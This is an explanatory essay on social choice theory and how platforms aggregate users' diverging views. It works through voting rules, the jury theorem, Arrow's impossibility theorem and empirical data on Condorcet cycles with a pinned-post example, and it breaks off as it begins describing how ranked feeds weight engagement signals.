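# Social choice theory and the aggregation of diverging user views in algorithmic systems

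## What does it mean to aggregate users' views, and does the rule matter?

Social choice theory studies procedures that turn many people's votes, preferences or judgements into one collective result. It began in eighteenth-century France, when the Marquis de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda, colleagues at the Academy of Sciences, defended different procedures for choosing among three or more candidates. The American economist Kenneth Arrow gave the subject its modern form in 1951 by setting out requirements that any reasonable procedure ought to meet and asking which procedures could meet them all. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, the field now influences economics, political science and philosophy and, more recently, computer science and biology.

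Social choice theory applies to any procedure that combines many opinions into one result. Most textbook examples are elections, but websites also run such procedures constantly. Suppose a discussion site has a hundred active users and three posts, A, B and C, and can pin only one post to the top of a page that everybody sees. The users disagree about which post it should be. The formula the site's software uses to choose a post based on their opinions is a voting rule, even if the engineers who wrote it thought of it as a sorting function.

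Personalisation sometimes removes the need to aggregate users' views. A music service can play jazz to the people who like it and something else to the rest, because one listener's playlist doesn't affect other listeners. But a public note labelling a post as misleading either appears under the post or does not, and if only the readers who already doubted the post could see it, it would miss the people who most need it. Comments under an article are an intermediate case. A site could order them separately for each reader, but readers who reply to one another need to see roughly the same conversation. A company that trains one language model for everybody has to decide how the model will answer a contested question, even if users can adjust its tone afterwards.

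### Ballots, profiles and rules

In social choice theory, a voter is anyone whose opinion goes into the procedure. On a platform, the voters are users, and the alternatives are the posts, notes or answers they judge. Each voter submits a ballot, and different types of ballot carry different amounts of information. A ranking lists all the alternatives from best to worst. An approval vote marks each alternative as acceptable or not, without ordering the acceptable ones; a like can be treated as an approval vote. A rating grades each alternative on a fixed scale, such as one to five stars. A pairwise comparison records which of two alternatives the voter prefers. A ranking of posts A, B and C contains three pairwise comparisons, whereas a user who has compared only A with B has given no information about C.

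A profile is the full collection of ballots, one from each voter. An aggregation rule takes any possible profile and returns a winner, a set of winners, a ranking or a score for each alternative. On the standard definition, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the rule is the mapping from votes to results, not the instructions for computing it, so two programs with different code implement the same rule if they always return the same result from the same votes. Many rules are possible even in a small vote. Three users choosing between two posts can produce eight profiles, and if each profile can lead to a win for either post or to a tie, there are 3⁸ = 6,561 rules. Most of them are absurd, such as the rule that always picks the post the second user voted against.

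Theorists narrow the choice of rules with axioms, precisely stated properties that a rule may or may not satisfy. Anonymity requires the result to depend only on how many people cast each ballot, not on who they are. Neutrality requires equal treatment of the alternatives. Positive responsiveness requires that extra support never hurt an alternative, and that it break a tie in that alternative's favour. In 1952 Kenneth May proved that, for a choice between two alternatives, majority rule is the only rule that satisfies all three axioms and gives a result for every possible combination of ballots.

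May's theorem is useful even to a designer who does not want majority rule, because it shows which conditions each alternative gives up. A site that attaches a warning label only when two-thirds of raters ask for one gives up neutrality, since "no label" wins by default. That may be reasonable, as the presumption of innocence is in a criminal trial. Counting some users' votes double violates anonymity instead.

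With three alternatives, there is no longer one clearly best rule, even when voters grade the candidates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* gives an example in which five voters grade three candidates from 0 to 4. The first candidate has the highest average grade, 2.6. The second has the highest median, 3, although two voters gave it zero. The third has neither, but three of the five voters grade it above the first candidate, and three grade it above the second. A site that shows an average star rating has therefore chosen one of several defensible rules.

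### Wanting different things and estimating one thing

Before choosing a rule, it helps to know what kind of disagreement the votes express. Users asked which post they want pinned may have different preferences, and combining their answers is preference aggregation. Combining answers about whether a photograph is genuine is information aggregation, because users are all estimating the same fact, and if they disagree, some of them are wrong. Young (1994), in *Optimal Group Decisions*, reports that the eighteenth-century founders of the subject mostly thought of voting as a search for the right answer, while most twentieth-century theorists thought of it as a fair compromise between conflicting values.

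The founding result on the factual side is Condorcet's jury theorem. It assumes that a question has one right answer out of two, that each voter has the same better-than-even chance of finding it, and that voters err independently. Under these assumptions, a majority is more likely to be right than any single voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. In Young's example, if a hundred people who are each right 60 per cent of the time split 55 to 45, that split is about 58 times more probable when the larger side is right than when the smaller side is.

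Both assumptions can fail. If voters are worse than a coin toss on some question, a larger crowd is more likely to be wrong. If they all copy a handful of opinion leaders, the crowd is no more reliable than the handful. Copying is an obvious worry on any site that shows users the running vote count before they vote.

When voters differ in skill and the aim is accuracy, equal votes are not the best rule. Young gives the example of a central bank committee of five in which two members have been right 90 per cent of the time and three 60 per cent. The best weight for a member who is right with probability p is log(p/(1 − p)), which gives each strong member about 5.4 times the weight of each weak one. The two strong members decide the outcome when they agree. When they split, the side with at least two weak members wins. If the members err independently, the weighted vote is right about 93 per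 cent of the time, while one strong member alone is right 90 per cent of the time and a simple majority of the five about 88 per cent.

None of this carries over easily to preferences. The formula uses p, the chance of being correct, but when two people want different things, neither preference is correct or incorrect. A film critic knows more about cinema than a viewer who just wants a comedy, but is no better placed to know what that viewer would enjoy tonight. The case for weighting preferences unequally rests on what people stand to gain or lose, not on their expertise. Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey showed in 2010 that total benefit is greatest when each person's weight is proportional to their stake in the decision. If three users would slightly prefer one outcome and two users would gain twice as much each from the other, the two should prevail, by four units to three.

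Real questions often mix disagreements about facts with disagreements about values. People who agree that crime should fall may disagree about whether more police or longer sentences would reduce it, and a criminologist's vote could reasonably count for more on that point. But if they disagree about how much liberty to trade for safety, neither side is making an error that a criminologist could correct. Similarly, one user may click a "report" button because they think a post is false, and another because they don't want it on the site. A site that weights reporters by their past accuracy treats every click as a claim that the post is false.

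### Six rules and a hundred users

Now let the hundred users rank the three posts, as follows.

| Users | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | A | B | C |
| 18 | B | A | C |
| 11 | B | C | A |
| 20 | C | A | B |
| 18 | C | B | A |

Plurality is the simplest rule: each user votes for their favourite post, and the post with the most votes wins. C gets 38 votes, A gets 33 and B gets 29, so the site pins C. Plurality counts only first choices, which matters here because 51 of the hundred users rank C last. The 62 users who didn't vote for C split their votes between A and B. In a straight contest, C would lose to A by 49 to 51 and to B by 38 to 62. Borda had noticed by 1784 that plurality can elect a candidate who would lose to every rival one against one.

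Instant runoff, which Australia uses for parliamentary elections, counts full rankings in rounds. Each round eliminates the post with the fewest first places and transfers its ballots to the next remaining post on each. B is eliminated first, with 29. Of its supporters, 18 rank A second and 11 rank C second, so A rises to 51, C rises to 49, and A wins. The rule favors a post with a solid block of first places and enough second places from supporters of eliminated posts. It disadvantages a post that many people like but few rank first. Here, 51 users rank B second, but those second places are never counted because B is eliminated in the first round.

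Instant runoff also has a stranger defect, in that a candidate can lose by gaining support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes 17 voters, of whom 6 rank A, B, C; 5 rank C, A, B; 4 rank B, C, A; and 2 rank B, A, C. Instant runoff eliminates C first, and A beats B by 11 to 6. If the last two voters move A up to first place, it eliminates B first instead, and C beats A by 9 to 8.

The Borda count gives a post one point for every post that a user ranks below it. With three posts, a first place is worth two points, a second place one and a last place nothing. A gets 66 points from its 33 first places and 38 from its second places, for a total of 104. B gets 58 and 51, for 109, and C gets 76 and 11, for 87. B wins, despite coming last in the plurality count, because the rule favours a high average position and 80 of the hundred users rank B first or second. A post can lose under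 Borda even when a majority of users rank it first. If 51 users ranked the posts A, B, C and the other 49 ranked them B, C, A, then B would beat A by 149 points to 102.

Copeland's rule compares every pair of posts to find which one more users prefer, then scores each post only by its wins and losses. A beats B by 53 to 47 and C by 51 to 49, so A has two wins, B has one and C has none. Margins don't affect the score, so A's two-vote win over C counts as much as B's 24-vote win over C. Procaccia (2025), in *Voting Rules*, describes a nearly identical rule from the thirteenth-century monk Ramon Llull, which also gives a point for a tie. A post that beats every other post head-to-head is a Condorcet winner, and a rule that always elects such a post whenever one exists is Condorcet consistent. Some profiles have no Condorcet winner. If one user ranks A, B, C, another B, C, A and a third C, A,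 B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one, and Copeland's rule gives a three-way tie.

Kemeny's rule chooses a ranking of all the posts instead of a single post. If 100 users each compare three pairs of posts, they make 300 judgements, and the rule picks the ranking that matches as many of them as possible. The ranking A, B, C matches 166 of the judgements, because 53 users put A over B, 51 put A over C and 62 put B over C.

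| Ranking | Pairwise judgements in agreement, out of 300 |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 166 |
| B, A, C | 160 |
| B, C, A | 158 |
| A, C, B | 142 |
| C, A, B | 140 |
| C, B, A | 134 |

So A wins again, and plurality's winner comes last. Unlike Copeland's rule, Kemeny's rule counts the size of each majority, but it gives every pair of posts on a ballot the same weight, however far apart they are ranked. *Bivariate Scoring Rules* (Lederer, 2024) contrasts this with Borda's rule, whose points treat a voter's preference for their first choice over their last as stronger than their preference for their first choice over their second.

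A practical objection to Kemeny's rule is that the best ranking can be slow to compute. The number of possible rankings grows from six for three posts to more than 3.6 million for ten, and no known method finds the best one quickly in every case. Singh and de Raaij (2026), in *The Epistemic Approach to Voting*, show how to state the task as an integer linear program, a standard form of optimisation problem, and note that existing solvers can handle programs with thousands of variables. That is adequate for a shortlist, but a site with millions of posts would need an approximation.

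Approval voting lets each user approve as many posts as they like, and the post with the most approvals wins. It rewards broad acceptability and asks little of voters. The rankings in the table above are not enough to determine the winner, because they do not show how many posts each user would approve. If every user approved only their first choice, C would win with 38 approvals. If every user approved their top two, B would win with 80. If the 18 users who rank B, A, C approved both B and A while everyone else approved only their first choice, A would win with 51. Advocates and critics of approval voting disagree about whether this flexibility is desirable. On a site that counts likes, it makes the winner depend partly on users' habits with the like button.

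The same set of opinions has thus produced three different pinned posts, and with more alternatives the rules can pick even more winners. Procaccia gives an example with a hundred voters and five alternatives in which plurality, Borda, instant runoff and any Condorcet-consistent rule pick four different winners. A two-round runoff, like the one used to elect the French president, would pick the fifth alternative.

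Such profiles are constructed to make a point, and the rules agree more often when voters have similar preferences. With only two posts, plurality, instant runoff, Borda, Copeland and Kemeny all reduce to majority rule. With three or more, if over half the users have the same favourite, all of these rules always choose it except Borda, which may not. The choice of rule matters most when support is split several ways and the leading posts are close.

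### Kemeny's rule as an estimate of the truth

Kemeny's rule has a second justification, which connects it to the jury theorem. Suppose the three posts are answers to a technical question, and users are trying to work out their correct order of accuracy. In Condorcet's simple model of user error, each user compares every pair of answers and identifies the better one with the same probability p, greater than one half. Each judgement is independent of all the others. Condorcet wanted the ranking most likely to be correct under this model. For three alternatives, he found that this ranking follows the majorities or, if they form a cycle, all but the smallest majority. For more than three, his instructions were so unclear that the Victorian mathematician Isaac Todhunter complained of their "obscurity and self-contradiction".

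Young (1988), in *Condorcet's Theory of Voting*, worked out what the instructions should have been. If a candidate for the true ranking agrees with m of the individual judgements and disagrees with n, then under Condorcet's model the probability of seeing exactly these votes is proportional to pᵐ(1 − p)ⁿ. For the ranking A, B, C, that expression is p¹⁶⁶(1 − p)¹³⁴. Since p is larger than 1 − p, the probability is highest for the ranking with the most agreements, which is Kemeny's ranking. Statisticians call this a maximum likelihood estimate.

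The method can find the ranking without a value for p, but confidence in the ranking depends on p. If users are right 60 per cent of the time, the votes in the table are about eleven times as probable under A, B, C as under B, A, C. If they are right 51 per cent of the time, the ratio is only about 1.3.

The model allows one user to judge A better than B, B better than C and C better than A, which would be odd for a person to believe. Singh and de Raaij then consider a variant, the Mallows model, in which every user holds a consistent ranking, and a ranking is rarer the more pairs it has in the wrong order. Kemeny's rule again gives the most likely true ranking.

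The most likely ranking does not always begin with the post most likely to be best, though. Young noted that Borda's rule is sometimes better at estimating the single best alternative, and the example of the hundred users shows why. The chance that A is best is the sum of the chances of the two rankings that begin with A. One of these fits the votes very well (166 agreements) and the other poorly (142), while the two that begin with B both fit fairly well (160 and 158). Suppose that all six rankings were equally plausible before the vote. If users are right 60 per cent of the time, A is about eight times as likely as B to be best. If they are right 51 per cent of the time, B is ahead, with a 43 per cent chance against 39 for A. A site that needs a single winner therefore has a statistical reason to prefer Borda if its raters are very unreliable and Kemeny if they are moderately good.

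All of this assumes that a correct order exists. When users differ in their values, the calculation still produces a ranking, but that ranking no longer estimates anything. Young accepts this and offers a separate argument for such cases, which goes back to the mathematician John Kemeny. If the distance between two rankings is the number of pairs on which they differ, Kemeny's ranking is the one with the smallest total distance from everybody's ballots. It is a kind of median opinion, and a plausible compromise even among people who are not looking for a correct order. Research on the statistical side continues, and *Can Statistical Models Capture Mamdani's Success?* (Pearce, Lipman and colleagues, 2026) examines the connection between voting rules and maximum likelihood, with an application to the 2025 New York City Democratic primary.

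### The case for A and the case for B

C has little claim to the top of the page beyond its 38 first-place rankings. The choice between A and B depends on an eighteenth-century dispute that is still unresolved. The case for A is that a majority prefers it to each alternative, so if the site pinned B, 53 users could fairly ask for A instead.

Condorcet also objected that Borda's method "takes into account elements which should be ignored", and the objection applies here. B leads A by five points overall, although A is six points ahead in the direct comparison between them, because B collects 62 points against C and A collects only 51. Opinions about C, which loses to both, have therefore decided whether A or B wins. This defect also allows manipulation. Young constructs a vote in which adding three weak options completely reverses Borda's order of the three serious ones. On a site that used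 Borda's rule, someone who could add weak posts might change the winner without changing anyone's mind.

Borda's defenders answer that those comparisons with C are informative, because the 11 users who rank B, C, A place A last, below C as well as B. But this is a crude measure of how strongly users feel, since the distance between two posts on a ballot depends on which other posts are on the list.

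The mathematician Donald Saari has a better argument, which starts with 11 users who rank A, B, C, 11 who rank B, C, A and 11 who rank C, A, B. Each post is first, second and last equally often in this group, so their opinions seem to cancel out. Without them, B beats A by 36 to 31 and beats C by 40 to 27 among the remaining 67 users. On this view, A was the majority's choice only because of a balanced group that should have had no effect.

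A supporter of A can dispute that the 33 users cancel out, because 22 of them prefer A to B and only 11 prefer B to A. Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki have proved that a rule that always elects the Condorcet winner cannot also keep its winners unchanged whenever a balanced group like this joins the vote, so a designer has to choose between the two properties. Arrow's theorem extends the difficulty from these two rules to every rule based on rankings.

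## What do the impossibility theorems rule out?

An impossibility theorem in social choice theory is a proof that no rule can have all of several properties that each look reasonable. Arrow's theorem is the most famous, and it is easiest to understand by starting with a vote between two posts, where the properties don't conflict.

When users choose between two options, majority rule is the only rule that accepts every combination of votes and satisfies anonymity, neutrality and positive responsiveness (May's theorem). To see why, suppose a hundred users vote between two posts, A and B. Anonymity means that only the totals matter. At 50 to 50, swapping the names of the posts leaves the totals unchanged, so neutrality requires a tie. If one user then switches from B to A, positive responsiveness makes A the winner at 51 to 49, and A still wins as more users switch. The same argument works for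 B.

A site that declares a tie unless two-thirds of its users favor the same option satisfies every condition but the last. It fails that one because switching one vote at 50 to 50 doesn't break the tie.

### Three posts and a cycle

With three posts, a site could try holding a majority vote on each pair. Condorcet showed in 1785 how this can fail, with the cycle produced by the rankings A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Each user's order is consistent, but the majorities go round in a circle, so whichever post the site pins, two of the three users would rather have a particular other one. (Majority votes on logically connected statements can contradict one another in a similar way.)

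No formula can rank one post above another in this vote if it must treat all users alike and all posts alike. Maskin (2024) gives the argument in *Borda’s Rule and Arrow’s Independence Condition*. Suppose the formula put A above B. Now rename the posts, so that A becomes B, B becomes C and C becomes A. This produces the same three ballots, cast by different users, so the formula must also put B above C and, after another renaming, C above A. These three rankings contradict one another, so the only possible result is a three-way tie.

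The cycle already yields a small impossibility theorem. Suppose a site wants the order of any two posts to depend only on how users order those two. It must then hold a separate vote on each pair, and if it also wants to meet May's conditions, it must decide every vote by majority rule. The cycle then leaves it without a ranking. Arrow proved that relaxing May's conditions, by giving some users more weight or some posts a head start, would not solve the problem.

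### Arrow's theorem

Arrow's theorem concerns rules that take a ranking from each person and return a ranking for the group, possibly with ties. (Rules that draw lots fall outside it.) The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states it with five conditions:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule accepts every possible combination of rankings.
- Ordering: the group's ranking covers all the alternatives and is consistent, so that if A is above B and B is above C, then A is above C.
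- Weak Pareto: if everybody ranks A above B, so does the group.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA): the group's order of A and B depends only on how people order A and B.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no one person whose every strict preference automatically becomes the group's.

If there are at least two people and at least three alternatives, no rule satisfies all five.

Under IIA, if each user orders A and B the same way in two profiles, the group must too, no matter how the users' rankings of C differ. The other conditions are very mild. For example, with 100 users, a rule could count one user's ballot forty times and still have no dictator, because the other 99 together could outvote that user. Majority voting on each pair satisfies every condition except the requirement that the group's preferences form an ordering.

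The simplified proof below, like Arrow's own, uses the idea of a decisive group. It assumes that a rule satisfies the first four conditions and, for brevity, that no user's ballot contains ties. A group of users is decisive if, for every pair of posts, whenever all its members rank one post above the other, the rule does too, however everyone else ranks them. The group of all users is decisive by weak Pareto. The proof shows that every decisive group with two or more members contains a smaller decisive group.

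Step one shows that a group that wins once against everyone else is decisive. Suppose all members of a group rank A above B, all other users rank B above A, and the rule puts A above B. By IIA, it will do so whenever users divide over A and B in this way. Now suppose the members rank the posts A, B, C, and everyone else puts B first, with A and C below it in either order. The rule still puts A above B, and it puts B above C because everybody does. By ordering, it therefore puts A above C. The outsiders could have ranked A and C either way, so by IIA the rule puts A above C whenever all the group's members do.

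A similar argument, in which the group's members rank C, A, B and everyone else puts A last, gives the group control over C against B. Repeating these two arguments with the posts in different roles extends this control to every pair.

Step two splits a decisive group into two parts and gives the users the three rankings of Condorcet's cycle.

| Users | Ranking |
|---|---|
| First part of the group | A, B, C |
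| Second part of the group | B, C, A |
| Everyone else | C, A, B |

The whole group prefers B to C, so the rule puts B above C. Only the first part prefers A to C, so if the rule puts A above C, the first part is decisive by step one. If the rule does not put A above C, then C is at least level with A, and B, which is above C, must also be above A. Only the second part prefers B to A, so in this case the second part is decisive.

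Either way, a smaller group can now do what the larger one could. If we start with a hundred users and split each group as evenly as possible, then after at most seven rounds only one user is left, and the rule copies all of that user's preferences. This user is a dictator, so no rule that satisfies the first four conditions can satisfy the fifth.

### What the familiar rules give up

Plurality, instant runoff, Borda, Copeland and Kemeny have no dictator, and all of them violate IIA. Three of them do so on the hundred ballots from the pinned-post example. Borda, for example, ranks B above A there. If every user moves C to the bottom of the ballot without changing the order of A and B, which affects A and B in the same way as deleting C, 53 ballots have the order A, B, C and 47 have B, A, C. Borda then ranks A above B.

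| Rule | Original vote | After everyone moves the third post to last place |
|---|---|---|
| Borda | B above A, 109 to 104 | A above B, 153 to 147 |
| Plurality | C above A, 38 to 33 | A above C, 51 to 49 |
| Instant runoff | C above B, since B goes out first | B above C, 62 to 38 |

Copeland's and Kemeny's rules follow the majority on every pair in this profile, so moving one post to last place never reverses their order of the other two. Their order of two posts can depend on how users rank a third only when there is a cycle. In the three-user cycle, Copeland's rule gives a tie. If the second user switches from B, C, A to B, A, C, the rule puts A above B, although no user has changed their order of A and B.

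Dropping one of the milder conditions instead helps little. A site could allow A to tie with B and B to tie with C even though A beats C. Allan Gibbard proved in 1969 that such a rule, if it keeps Arrow's other conditions, must have an oligarchy, a set of users who jointly decide everything and each of whom can block the group from strictly preferring an option they oppose. If the oligarchy includes everybody, any two posts that users disagree about are tied. Without weak Pareto, a site could publish a fixed order and ignore its users entirely. Philosophers have objected to weak Pareto, for example because it can conflict with individual rights, but few people would want a fixed order instead. The serious proposals restrict the rankings that users hold, weaken IIA or collect more detailed information than rankings.

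### Opinions on a single line

Arrow's proof assumes that users might hold the rankings that produce the cycle. In 1948 the Scottish economist Duncan Black described a common situation in which they would never hold those rankings. Suppose five users are choosing a limit on how many comments each person may post per day, and their ideal limits are 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each user likes a limit less the further it is from their ideal in either direction. Such preferences are called single-peaked.

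The limit of 20, the middle user's ideal, then beats every other limit. The users whose ideals are 5, 10 and 20 vote for it over any higher limit, and those whose ideals are 20, 50 and 100 vote for it over any lower one. Black proved that for any odd number of voters with single-peaked preferences, the median voter's favourite is a Condorcet winner and the majorities never form a cycle. Under this restriction, majority voting satisfies the rest of Arrow's conditions.

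If three posts lie on a line, nobody with single-peaked preferences ranks the middle one last. The preferences in Condorcet's cycle can't be single-peaked, because each post comes last on somebody's ballot and so none can be the middle one. The hundred users' preferences aren't single-peaked either, since 29 users rank A last, 20 rank B last and 51 rank C last. But their majorities still give the consistent order A, B, C. Single-peaked preferences are therefore not necessary to prevent a cycle, although they are sufficient.

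The guarantee depends on what users think, which a designer can't choose. A comment limit varies along one dimension, but posts can differ in accuracy, humour and political slant at once. The guarantee also doesn't help when people are dividing something up. In his Nobel lecture, *The Possibility of Social Choice* (1999), the economist Amartya Sen points out that majority rule tends to be thoroughly inconsistent when everyone just wants a larger share. Suppose three equally large groups of users are dividing ten places on a front page. A split of 6, 4 and 0 loses to 0, 6 and 4, because the second and third groups both gain. That split loses to 4, 0 and 6, which loses to the original split.

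Discussion might bring opinions closer to lying along a single line by getting people to agree on what the question is, even if they still disagree about the answer. Christian List and colleagues compared participants' preferences before and after deliberative polls, in which a sample of citizens discusses an issue at length. Their results, published in 2013, fit this idea, but the idea needs further testing, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

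### Weakening independence

Maskin agrees that a voting rule should rule out spoilers, as IIA requires, but objects to IIA on another point. In his example, which uses names from the 2016 Republican primaries, 40 per cent of voters rank Trump, Kasich, Rubio; 25 per cent rank Rubio, Kasich, Trump; and 35 per cent rank Kasich, Trump, Rubio. Trump wins under plurality, although 60 per cent prefer Kasich to him, because Rubio takes first places that Kasich would otherwise get. A sensible rule that satisfied IIA would put Kasich above Trump, just as it would if Rubio's supporters ranked Rubio last.

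But IIA also prevents a rule from using a ballot's evidence about how strongly someone feels, which Borda's defenders rely on. Maskin gives that evidence a firmer basis. An observer with no prior information that distinguishes the posts should expect the gap between how much a user likes B and how much they like A to be larger, on average, if the user ranks C between them.

Maskin's modified IIA lets the group ranking depend on this evidence. It requires the group to keep its order of A and B only when every user keeps the same order of A and B and the same number of other alternatives between them. The modified condition still rules out plurality and instant runoff, because both let Rubio spoil the election without any voter changing whether they rank him between Kasich and Trump.

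Maskin then proves that Borda's rule is the only one that satisfies modified IIA together with unrestricted domain, anonymity, neutrality, positive responsiveness, a technical continuity condition and a requirement about combining groups of voters. Under this last requirement, if several separate groups each produce the same ranking without ties, the alternative at the top of that ranking also wins when the groups vote together. Almost every rule in use meets the requirements other than modified IIA, so that condition is what distinguishes Borda's rule from them.

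In the pinned-post example, 47 users prefer B to A and 53 prefer A to B. Borda's rule in effect counts 11 of the 47 twice because they rank C between B and A, so the 47 count as 58 and outweigh the 53.

One drawback of this solution is that it implicitly compares people. Under Borda's rule, a person who puts B two places above A exactly cancels out two people who put A one place above B. Maskin acknowledges this and notes that the comparison follows from his axioms taken together, though none of them mentions it. A second drawback is that the argument about gaps assumes the observer can't tell the alternatives apart in advance. That is plausible when a constitution fixes a rule for unknown future candidates, but much less plausible on open sites, where anybody can add posts to sway a Borda count.

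### Ratings and the comparison of people

Another way to avoid the impossibility result is to ask users for ratings. If a site adds up star ratings, C's ratings don't affect whether A's total is higher than B's, so the rule satisfies IIA. Arrow did not consider such rules, because he held that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning". Economists use "utility" to mean how well an outcome serves a person or how much they want it. In the 1930s, Lionel Robbins and others had persuaded most economists that nobody could scientifically compare one person's utility with another's.

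Sen asked what extra information a rule would need to escape Arrow's impossibility. A site might learn from ratings how much more a given user likes A than B. It might also be able to compare that user's ratings with somebody else's. Sen had proved in 1970 that Arrow's impossibility still applies to every rule that uses the first kind of information without the second. Suppose one user gives A 6 and B 4, and another gives A 3 and B 6. B has the higher total, 10 to 9. But if the users' scales can't be compared, the first user could have doubled both numbers and reported 12 and 8, and then A would win by 15 to 14. A rule that has to treat the two reports as equivalent therefore can't rely on the sum.

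Even limited comparisons between people remove the impossibility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out which comparisons allow which rules.

| What can be compared across people | Example | A rule it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Ann's preference for A over B is twice as strong as her preference for B over C | None that meets Arrow's conditions |
| Levels | Ann is worse off under A than Ben is under B | Choose the option whose worst-off person is best off |
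| Gains and losses | Ann gains twice as much from A as Ben loses | Choose the option with the highest total |
| Position relative to a shared zero | Ann is below the line under A, and Ben is above it | Choose the option that leaves the fewest people below the line |

These rules can disagree. An option that delights 99 users and makes one miserable may have the highest total welfare but leave its worst-off user worse off than any other option would. Comparing welfare between people avoids the impossibility but requires an ethical choice about whose gains and losses matter most. Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, adds that even when both levels and differences of welfare are comparable, the available rules must still ignore a range of questions about who gets what.

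The comparisons can be rough. In Sen's example, the emperor Nero surely gained less from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans combined lost. Anyone can accept this without having a common scale for two people's happiness. Sen calls this partial comparability and shows that it is often enough to settle a decision.

Deciding what a platform should compare is harder. Sen warns against relying only on reported satisfaction, because people who live with long deprivation often lower their expectations and learn to take pleasure in very little. He would rather compare what people are able to do and be. A platform can't easily observe that, and usually has only clicks and star ratings.

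Star ratings are comparable only if the stars mean the same thing to everyone. If one user gives five stars to anything readable and another reserves them for masterpieces, a four from the second may be higher praise than a five from the first. Maskin adds that there is no good way to check a rating. An experimenter can test whether someone prefers A to B by offering them the choice, but no similar test shows how strong the preference is. Choices between gambles give some measure, but it also reflects the person's attitude to risk. Users can also exaggerate their ratings even when there are only two options, since someone who slightly prefers A can give it five stars and B one. Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved that users can gain by misreporting rankings too, but only when there are at least three possible winners.

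Approval votes are the simplest ratings. Counting them satisfies IIA if each user applies a fixed standard, but many people probably don't. A user who likes the better half of the posts on the screen may withdraw a like from A when a stronger post appears, which can change the order of A and B.

### How often do the failures occur?

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem*, some people follow the political scientist William Riker in taking the theorem to show that democracy, understood as government by the will of the people, is an "incoherent illusion". Others reply that it is unreasonable to demand all of Arrow's conditions, so the theorem reveals no important limit on collective decisions.

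The theorem is narrower than Riker's reading. It shows that for every rule there is at least one profile, or pair of profiles, where one of the conditions fails. It doesn't show how common those profiles are or that all rules fail equally often. With the hundred users' ballots, plurality violates IIA even though the majorities are consistent. Copeland's rule can violate IIA only if at least one of the profiles involved contains a cycle or a tied majority, which is a large advantage if cycles are rare.

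Sen also thinks people read too much into how easily impossibility theorems turn up. A theorist who wants to single out one rule keeps adding axioms until only that rule remains, and one more axiom may eliminate it too. A proof in favour of a particular rule is therefore always close to an impossibility. The importance of either result depends on whether its axioms are worth having.

How often cycles occur depends on how people's opinions vary. Real voters don't pick their rankings at random, but if three voters each picked one of the six rankings of three options that way, 12 of the 216 possible profiles would produce a cycle, or about 5.6 per cent. The figure approaches 9 per cent as the number of voters grows, and it rises further with more options.

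The largest test on national elections found almost no cycles. Barbaro and Kurella (2025), in *On the prevalence of Condorcet’s paradox*, used surveys taken after 253 elections in 59 countries, in which respondents rated parties or candidates on an 11-point scale. They turned each person's ratings into a ranking and used the rankings to determine the result of every head-to-head contest. No cycle prevented a Condorcet winner in any of the 212 parliamentary elections. A cycle did so in one of the 41 presidential elections, Peru's in 2011, but it disappeared when they weighted the sample to correct for under-represented groups of voters. Across all the elections, only five of the 8,099 sets of three parties or candidates formed a cycle.

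To account for sampling error in the surveys, Barbaro and Kurella redrew each sample 10,000 times. In 198 of the parliamentary elections, no redraw produced a cycle. Even very close contests did not readily produce one. In the 2017 Dutch survey, the centrist party D66 beat the conservative VVD by 342 respondents to 327, and the VVD beat the green party GroenLinks by 376 to 368. Reversing both results would have created a cycle. But the only strict ranking that favors both reversals is GroenLinks, VVD, D66, and just 50 of the 938 respondents held it. Most of the others had preferences that worked against at least one of the reversals.

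Black's theorem helps explain this, although no large electorate exactly meets its condition that all voters have single-peaked preferences. In the Dutch case, about 80 per cent of respondents had single-peaked preferences over the three parties, and fewer than 20 per cent ranked D66 last. More generally, Barbaro and Kurella found that people rated parties lower the further the parties were from them on the left–right scale. It seems to be enough for most voters to roughly agree on where the options fall along a common scale.

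The same surveys show that the choice of rule can matter even without a cycle. Borda's winner was also the Condorcet winner 93.4 per cent of the time. Plurality sometimes did worse, most strikingly in Mexico's presidential election of 2000. Vicente Fox won the most votes, but according to the survey data he would have lost to each of his rivals in a one-on-one contest, just as post C would, while the candidate who would have beaten everybody came third. The Institute for Mathematics and Democracy's *empirical analysis of ranked choice voting methods* also compared rules, using about 4,000 real ranked-ballot elections and millions of simulated ones, and found that instant runoff and Condorcet methods performed best.

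National elections may be an unusually easy case, because voters know the parties and can place most of them on a familiar scale. Boehmer and Schaar (2023), in *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Ranking Data*, studied very different data, including sports results, music charts and university league tables. A "voter" in their data might be one stage of the Tour de France or one day's chart. They drew 500 small elections from each dataset, with 30 voters and 15 candidates each, and 86 per cent of these had a strict Condorcet winner. Another 8 per cent had a candidate that lost to no other but tied with at least one, which an even number of voters makes more likely. In the remaining 6 per cent, every candidate lost to at least one other, so there must have been a cycle.

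The rules also diverged more in elections without a strict Condorcet winner. Plurality and Borda chose the same candidate in 74 per cent of all the elections, but in only 34 per cent of those without such a winner, even after Boehmer and Schaar excluded the most extreme dataset, which ranked cities by twelve measures of quality of life. Only 37 per cent of the elections in that dataset had a strict Condorcet winner, and about a third had a cycle at the top.

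In the city data, the criteria act as the voters, and Arrow's theorem still applies. A cheap city may be neither safe nor clean, and there is no left–right scale to give the rankings a common structure. A website that orders posts by combining a dozen unrelated signals resembles the city ranking more than a Dutch election, so it can't assume that cycles will be rare.

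## How does a ranked feed add up its users' signals?

Users of X, formerly Twitter, write roughly 400 million posts a day but read only a few hundred each, according to *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* (2025). Software chooses which posts each user sees by collecting candidates, scoring them and showing the highest-scoring ones. Users seldom say what they want to see, so the software relies mainly on what they like, reply to, share or spend time reading. Platforms call these actions engagement.

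### Engagement as a vote

In 2023 Twitter became the first major platform to publish its formula for combining these actions. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explains it in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* (2023). Machine-learning models estimate the probability that a particular user will take each of several actions on a post. The software multiplies each probability by a fixed weight and adds up the results. For user u and post i,

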